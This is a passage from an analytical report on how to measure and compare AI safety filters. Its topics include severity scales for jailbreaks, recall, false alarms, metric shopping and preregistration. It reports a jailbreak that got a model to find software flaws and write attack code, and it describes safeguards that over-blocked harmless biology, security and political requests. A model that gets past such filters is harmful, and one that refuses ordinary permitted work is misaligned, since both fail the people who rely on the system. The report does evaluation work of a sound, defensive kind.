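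Counting vulnerabilities also gives minor and disastrous ones equal weight. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, levels 1 to 4 get weights of 1, 5, 25 and 125. A filter with ten level-1 jailbreaks would then have a total severity of 10, and a filter with one level-4 jailbreak would have 125, although a plain count makes the first filter look ten times worse.

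The scale's ratings depend on what other tools can do, which is a weakness, at least for tracking a filter over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. It would rate zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A filter's weighted score can therefore improve without any change to the filter.

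Still, an incident in June 2026 shows why some rating of severity is necessary. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. The jailbreak would therefore rate at or near zero on the scale. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers can check it by running the weaker models.

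Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That figure is recall on a single known technique, and attackers can switch to another, as the automated attacker did with prompt injections in Chen and colleagues' tests.

A filter's recall also applies only to the traffic it screens. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If a tenth of dangerous requests went through an unfiltered channel, a filter that caught 95% of the rest would catch only 85.5% of all dangerous requests. Contractors are presumably much less likely than the public to seek a weapon, so the actual loss of recall was probably far smaller.

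### Support for people at risk

Some filters flag users who may need help, for example because they are thinking about suicide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists user wellbeing among its standard safety evaluations. How much harm a false alarm does here depends almost entirely on what the system does next. Adding a helpline number to a reply is a small nuisance to someone who doesn't need it, but an unnecessary police visit could be traumatic.

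The same detector may need a different threshold for each action it triggers. If failing to show a helpline number to someone at risk is as bad as showing it unnecessarily to 999 people, the system should show it whenever the risk is above 0.1%. If failing to send help is as bad as three unnecessary police visits, the system should call the police only when the risk is above 25%. These thresholds work only if the detector's scores are calibrated, and most guard models' scores aren't.

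Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are at risk. Filter A would reach 250 more of them than Filter B but raise about 49,000 more false alarms, or 196 for each extra person reached. That is probably acceptable if the filter's response is to show a helpline number, but far too many if it is to send the police. A metric that combines the two error rates without accounting for the response gives the same result in both cases, so an evaluator should report both rates and weight each by the harm that type of error would do.

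Net benefit suits this decision better than it suits decisions about misuse, because the same person mostly bears the consequences of both kinds of error. Recall on ordinary test data is also more trustworthy here because, although some people hide their distress, few are trying to defeat the filter.

### Recall first or false alarms first

Harsh and colleagues ranked guard models by recall because they considered missed harm the greater risk. Chu and colleagues, who developed TWGuard, the guard model for Taiwanese users, put more weight on false positives. They say that false positives in their own deployments at the telecom company Chunghwa can badly degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. They therefore consider Qwen3Guard's strict mode less practical, because it triples the model's false-positive rate to 3.9%, even though it improves F1.

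Eighteen of the strict mode's 21 false alarms on the test involved politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, written as if by Taiwan's president. A company that blocked such requests would be restricting ordinary political discussion.

Their results also make it possible to estimate how many false alarms higher recall would add. A version of TWGuard trained on an even mix of safe and unsafe prompts, without artificially generated examples, caught 97.7% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The main version caught 94.0% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. Chu and colleagues identified 48 of the 21,012 chatbot prompts they collected as unsafe, or about 0.2%, although their automatic screening may have missed some. At that prevalence, the more sensitive version would raise roughly 175 extra false alarms for each extra unsafe prompt it caught.

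That figure is rough, because it depends on five more catches and eight more false alarms in a small test. But putting a low false alarm rate first is right for this product, because few people would accept 175 wrong blocks to stop one more insult or crude sexual question, especially since the chatbot can still refuse whatever the filter lets through. Chu and colleagues told their annotators to label a sensitive prompt as unsafe only if the filter, rather than the chatbot, should deal with it.

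Biological weapons are a very different case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. The threat isn't purely hypothetical, since CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

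A very high false-positive rate was also easier to defend because blocked queries went to a less capable Claude model, so most users still got an answer, and because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. If one biology query in a million came from someone who could use the answer to build a weapon, blocking every biology query would mean treating one miss as about as bad as a million downgraded answers. That seems reasonable for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

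But the safeguards also disrupted users' work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports of harmless requests that triggered the safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who complained that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". False alarms can also drive customers away. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models says its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

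An average can make such complaints look rare. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. If security researchers accounted for 1% of sessions and the safeguards interrupted every one, those sessions would add only one percentage point to that figure. The 5% is hard to compare with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report, because theirs is a share of queries rather than sessions. If a session had 20 queries and interventions were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries.

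In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer fallbacks, its term for queries that go to the weaker model. It says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figure. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the classifier got better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones.

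The meaning of such figures can also change between announcements. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the 85% now refers to a reduction in flags on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The same page describes the change in cybersecurity both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows the newer model to look for software vulnerabilities. When a company permits something it used to block, interventions fall even if the classifier is no more accurate.

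Anthropic also published a more direct measure of how much its safeguards hinder users. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but vetted users of Mythos get looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they made Fable fail about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Some of this blocking may have been intended, because Anthropic's policy also restricts some legitimate security work. A company could run the same comparison on its customers' typical tasks and report the result alongside recall.

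Giving vetted users looser safeguards also reduces the conflict between the two views. A biologist whose identity and employer the company has checked is less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous user asking the same question, so the company can accept lower recall for the biologist in return for fewer false alarms.

For some models, no threshold may be good enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Holding a model back is equivalent to blocking every request, which minimizes expected loss when missing a harmful request is bad enough and the available filters still miss too many.

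## Metric shopping and how to prevent it

Metric shopping is choosing the metric, threshold or judge after seeing which one favours the preferred result. An evaluator who already has the results can still change:

- the metric, for example from accuracy to F1
- the threshold, which can be the same for every filter or the best one for each
- the label mapping, such as whether Qwen3Guard's "controversial" counts as unsafe
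- the judge that decides whether a reply is harmful
- the number of attempts an attacker gets
- the test set, or which of its items count
- the averaging, which can give equal weight to each test set or to each item

Changing the threshold alone can shift scores a lot. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guard models in Southeast Asian languages, found that the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. The score of Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, barely changed. An evaluator could therefore favor Gemma by using the standard threshold of 0.5, or favor the guard models by using 0.1.

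### The chance of winning on something

Suppose two filters are equally good, so each has a 50% chance of coming out ahead on any metric. With five independent metrics, the chance that a given filter leads on at least one of them is

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32, or about 97%

Metrics calculated from the same decisions are usually correlated, because a lucky catch raises recall, precision, accuracy and F1 together. If all five always agreed, the chance would be only 50%.

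In a case in between, our filter's score on each of the five metrics is a separate random draw, while its rival gets a single draw that counts on all five. If all six draws come from the same bell curve, our filter loses on every metric only when the rival's draw is the highest of the six. That happens one time in six, so our filter leads on at least one metric 83% of the time. The correlation between its margins on any two metrics is 0.5 here. If the correlation were 0.9, our filter would lead on at least one metric about 65% of the time.

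Some metrics always rank filters identically. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* gives the example of the Dice score and intersection over union, which both measure how well an algorithm outlines an object. The Dice score is F1 applied to pixels, and intersection over union equals F1 / (2 − F1), so both scores give the same ranking on any one image. The paper also cites an analysis of 138 imaging contests, in three of which the organizers unknowingly ranked entrants on two versions of the same metric.

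Metric shopping is even easier when metrics trade off against each other than when they are independent. If two filters use the same classifier, one at a loose threshold and the other at a strict one, the loose filter has higher recall and the strict filter has a lower false-positive rate, so each is practically certain to lead on at least one metric.

Coming first is harder in a larger field. Among 15 equally good filters, each would have a 29% chance of coming first on at least one of five independent metrics. With 40 independent combinations of metric, threshold and test set, the chance rises to 94%.

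### Selection, revision and habit

A favourable metric in a published comparison doesn't show that anyone went looking for it. The evaluator may have used the field's standard metric, or may have replaced a bad one for good reasons, as Google DeepMind's researchers seem to have done when they changed their cost weights and disclosed the change.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about prompts. A researcher who tried 15 versions before settling on one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, because developing a prompt takes trial and error. But readers need to know about the other 14, since the researcher may have kept the version that produced the expected result.

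Outsiders can rarely prove an evaluator's intent, but they can check whether the evaluator wrote a plan before the test, whether the report discloses any changes to it, and whether those changes helped the evaluator's own product. An evaluator who chooses the wrong metric out of habit isn't being dishonest, but a company that buys a filter based on that metric is as badly off as if the choice had been deliberate.

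### Two rankings led by F1

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) collects 40 datasets because guard models had no standard test and results from different papers were hard to compare. Its leaderboard ranks 15 models by the average of six F1 scores, two for English prompts and replies and four for prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish.

The organisers decided against AUPRC because they found it overemphasised precision at the expense of recall and hid important details. That is a fair reason if missed harm matters most. But F1 hides details too, and the leaderboard doesn't give recall or false-positive rates. Its sections on detailed results and reproducibility are marked "coming soon".

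IBM's Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places. IBM Research's announcement, *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, gives the scores of the top four as 86% and 85% without mentioning F1, so readers could easily mistake them for the share of correct decisions.

There is no sign that IBM shopped for this metric. The leaderboard comes from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who published their benchmark before IBM released the models. IBM's first place doesn't depend on the averaging either, because a Granite Guardian model has the highest F1 in all six columns. Averaging matters more for lower-ranked models such as MD-Judge, which ranks 11th overall but would be fifth on the two English columns alone and is second on English replies.

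IBM chose to publicise the result. Companies have less reason to announce rankings they lost, so customers will tend to hear about rankings from the companies that did well in them.

Average F1 is also the headline number in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA. Several of the guard models it compares are NVIDIA's own. That is a reason to look closely, but it isn't evidence of metric shopping. Artificial Analysis discloses the partnership and says it did the analysis independently. It also publishes its prompts and each model's recall, response times and share of safe content allowed, and concludes that there is no single best guardrail.

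Some of Artificial Analysis's choices could still have affected the ranking. It ran NVIDIA's models with their own documented prompts or settings, but had to write a safety policy for ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four categories Google advertises for it, which probably made the model's task harder.

The average gives equal weight to three test sets so that the largest doesn't dominate. One of them, ToxicChat, has 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic. Another, XSTest, has 450 prompts, of which 200 are unsafe. If Filter A and Filter B kept their usual error rates on these two sets, their F1 scores would be:

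| | ToxicChat | XSTest | Average of the two | All prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Filter B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Intervention A looks better if each test set counts equally, but intervention B looks better if each prompt does. Both weightings are defensible, so an evaluator who wants readers to trust the choice should make it before seeing the scores.

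### How often people report selectively

The best measurements come from medicine, because many clinical trials register a primary outcome before they start and anyone can compare it with the published one. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 130 of 389 trials (33%) had changed at least one primary outcome. Among COVID-19 trials, 104 of 212 (49%) did so, according to *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, and only 16 of the reports justified the change. In 21 of those trials, only the outcome's time frame or metric changed, which is the closest parallel to metric shopping.

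In *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) stress that a change in a trial's outcomes doesn't prove bias by itself. They describe a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 changes that researchers could assess favoured a statistically significant result. But in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, only 6 of 16 did. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so probably either the bias varies between fields or the two research teams judged it differently.

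Prieto and colleagues also describe a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, where 1 means the treatment had no effect. Changing what counts as "harmful" could similarly alter the result of a comparison of filters.

Medical imaging contests show how much room there is for manipulation, though not how often it happens. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, reviewed 150 contests, whose organisers had used 97 different metrics and usually gave no reason for their choice. In many of the contests, algorithms had to outline organs or tumours. In one of these, the algorithm that ranked tenth and last on the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between two outlines, ranked first on a variant that ignores the largest 5% of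 gaps.

Entrants could also gain by leaving out their worst cases, because several contests ignored missing results when averaging. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated that a quarter of 419 losing algorithms could have won this way. A guard model that declines to judge difficult items would benefit in the same way if the evaluator dropped them.

For AI companies, the most direct evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between replies from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

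To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With independent errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their experiment involved selecting among models, and selecting among metrics inflates results in the same way.

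Nobody knows how common metric shopping is among developers of safety filters, because so few registered plans exist to compare with the published results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 635 AI benchmarks, and none of the benchmark records linked to a preregistration. Some plans may exist without a link, but *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration.

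### Fixing the plan in advance

If an evaluator publishes a primary metric before the test, readers can tell when the report uses a different one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that the plan also fix the harm categories, the sampling method, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, and the criteria for the final decision. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* adds rules for refused and malformed answers, which are easy to adjust later if the plan doesn't fix them. As the COVID-19 trials show, someone also has to compare the report with the plan.

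A preregistered plan proves little if the evaluator could have run the test before writing it, and anyone can quickly run an existing guard model on a public dataset. For studies that use a language model to label data, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the whole method, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

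Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect. A combination that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. Checking the same combination on the next model would therefore have blocked most false results but let through about a quarter.

An evaluator could use the same approach for the judge in a test of refusal methods, but would have to wait for a new model and check its accuracy. In a comparison of guard models, collecting new test items after registering the plan should work about as well.

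The plan also needs a rule for thresholds, and the simplest is to use the same one for every model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses 0.5 throughout so that nobody can tune each model to its best setting before comparing them. This prevents shopping, but it isn't neutral, because it would penalise the guard models in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that work best at around 0.1.

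Comparing filters at the same false-positive rate is fairer, as long as the evaluator sets the thresholds on separate data. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter, matches each rival's published false-positive rate but chooses the threshold on the same items used for scoring. The report acknowledges that this slightly inflates the filter's F1. Its headline F1 uses a threshold chosen on other data.

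Even a plan that names the primary metric in advance can name a self-serving one. A developer whose filter has high recall but many false alarms can choose recall, and nobody could accuse the developer of switching metrics.

### Publishing more than one number

The four counts let readers calculate any metric that depends on yes-or-no decisions, so an evaluator can no longer hide a poor result by omitting the metric that shows it. Scores and labels for each item are more useful because they also let readers try other thresholds and check whether two filters fail on the same items. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can release the scores under item numbers. But none of this shows whether the evaluator left out results from other test sets.

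Most published results leave out details needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their collection were reported without at least one basic setting, such as how much randomness the model used.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports recall at several false-positive rates, which makes it harder to show only the rate at which one filter wins. The chosen rates could still all be too high for the product. More comparisons also make it more likely that a filter will win one by chance. If two filters are equally good, five independent comparisons at 95% confidence have a 23% chance of producing at least one apparently significant difference. Requiring 99% confidence for each comparison reduces that chance to about 5%.

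A table of which option wins at each cost ratio shows how much the result depends on a judgement about harm, and it lets readers with different views find their own answer. But the evaluator still chooses the range of ratios and the options to include. For example, Hu's chart of moderation models left out the option of having no filter.

### Outside evaluators and matching records

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that better methods can't remove a developer's conflict of interest, and that only independent evaluation addresses it. But Chatbot Arena was independent of the companies it ranked, and its rules still let some of them hide bad scores. Singh and colleagues want it to publish every score permanently, including those of versions of models tested privately.

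A second evaluator is a useful check, but Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Differences in set-up may explain much of the disagreement.

Outside evaluators can also keep their test data secret, which stops developers from tuning to it. NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it is starting with models that read images as well as text. It therefore won't settle disputes about safety filters soon.

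Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software addresses a different problem, which is that people often compare scores that aren't comparable. Its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, explains that each score has a record of the dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and testing software. The software compares two scores only if all five match, so an F1 at the best threshold can't appear in the same ranking as an F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

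The records also flag results on the filter's training data and show a missing score as a dash instead of a zero. This prevents misleading comparisons, but a developer can still choose which results to submit. Strict matching also leaves fewer filters to compare.

### Official guidance

Most official guidance supports these remedies but doesn't cover safety filters directly. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks. Separate NIST work offers a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

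In August, NIST also proposed a framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). A custom test can fit a product better than a public benchmark, but it gives the evaluator more choices, which makes a dated plan more important.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls preregistration best practice. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document also tells evaluators to match metrics to their objectives, check model judges against human judgments, keep full logs and report uncertainty. However, it excludes safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusals.

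The network recommends, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. That split would need adjusting for filters. With 4,000 benign items, it would leave 800 to 1,200 for the final test, but confirming a false-positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000, even with no false alarms. The network does add that absolute numbers usually matter more than percentages.

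The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal ban on metric shopping. Article 9(8), reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires companies to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A company that picked its metric after the test would break this rule, but one that picked a flattering metric beforehand might not. The rule applies only to high-risk uses such as hiring, so it presumably doesn't cover most chatbot filters.

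The network notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations of general-purpose models to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. An evaluation could meet those standards even if the evaluators had not fixed a metric in advance.

### A reporting template

The template below is for comparing two classifiers, with made-up entries for Filter A and Filter B. The evaluator should date and publish the first five rows before the test. For refusal methods, the plan should also name the judge, give its error rates against human labels and fix the number of attempts.

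| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which filter, if any, should block requests automatically |
| Primary metric | Expected cost per million requests, if 100 are harmful and one miss is as bad as 500 false alarms |
| Threshold rule | Each developer's default setting |
| Test data | 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, all newer than the plan |
| Unclear verdicts and refusals | Count as flags |
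| Counts | A: 950 caught, 50 missed, 50 false alarms, 950 let through. B: 700 caught, 300 missed, 1 false alarm, 999 let through |
| Recall, with 95% interval | A: 95% (93% to 96%). B: 70% (67% to 73%) |
| False-positive rate, with 95% interval | A: 5% (3.7% to 6.5%). B: 0.1% (0.003% to 0.6%) |
| Primary result, in false alarms (lower is better) | B: 16,000. No filter: 50,000. A: 52,500 |
| Best option at other cost ratios | No filter below 14, B from 14 to 1,960, A from 1,960 to about 190,000, block everything above that |
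| Other metrics calculated | On the test set, A leads on accuracy and F1, and B leads on precision |
| Earlier tests and changes to the plan | One trial run on 50 other requests; no changes |
| Evaluator and funding | An outside laboratory, paid by the company that will use the filter |
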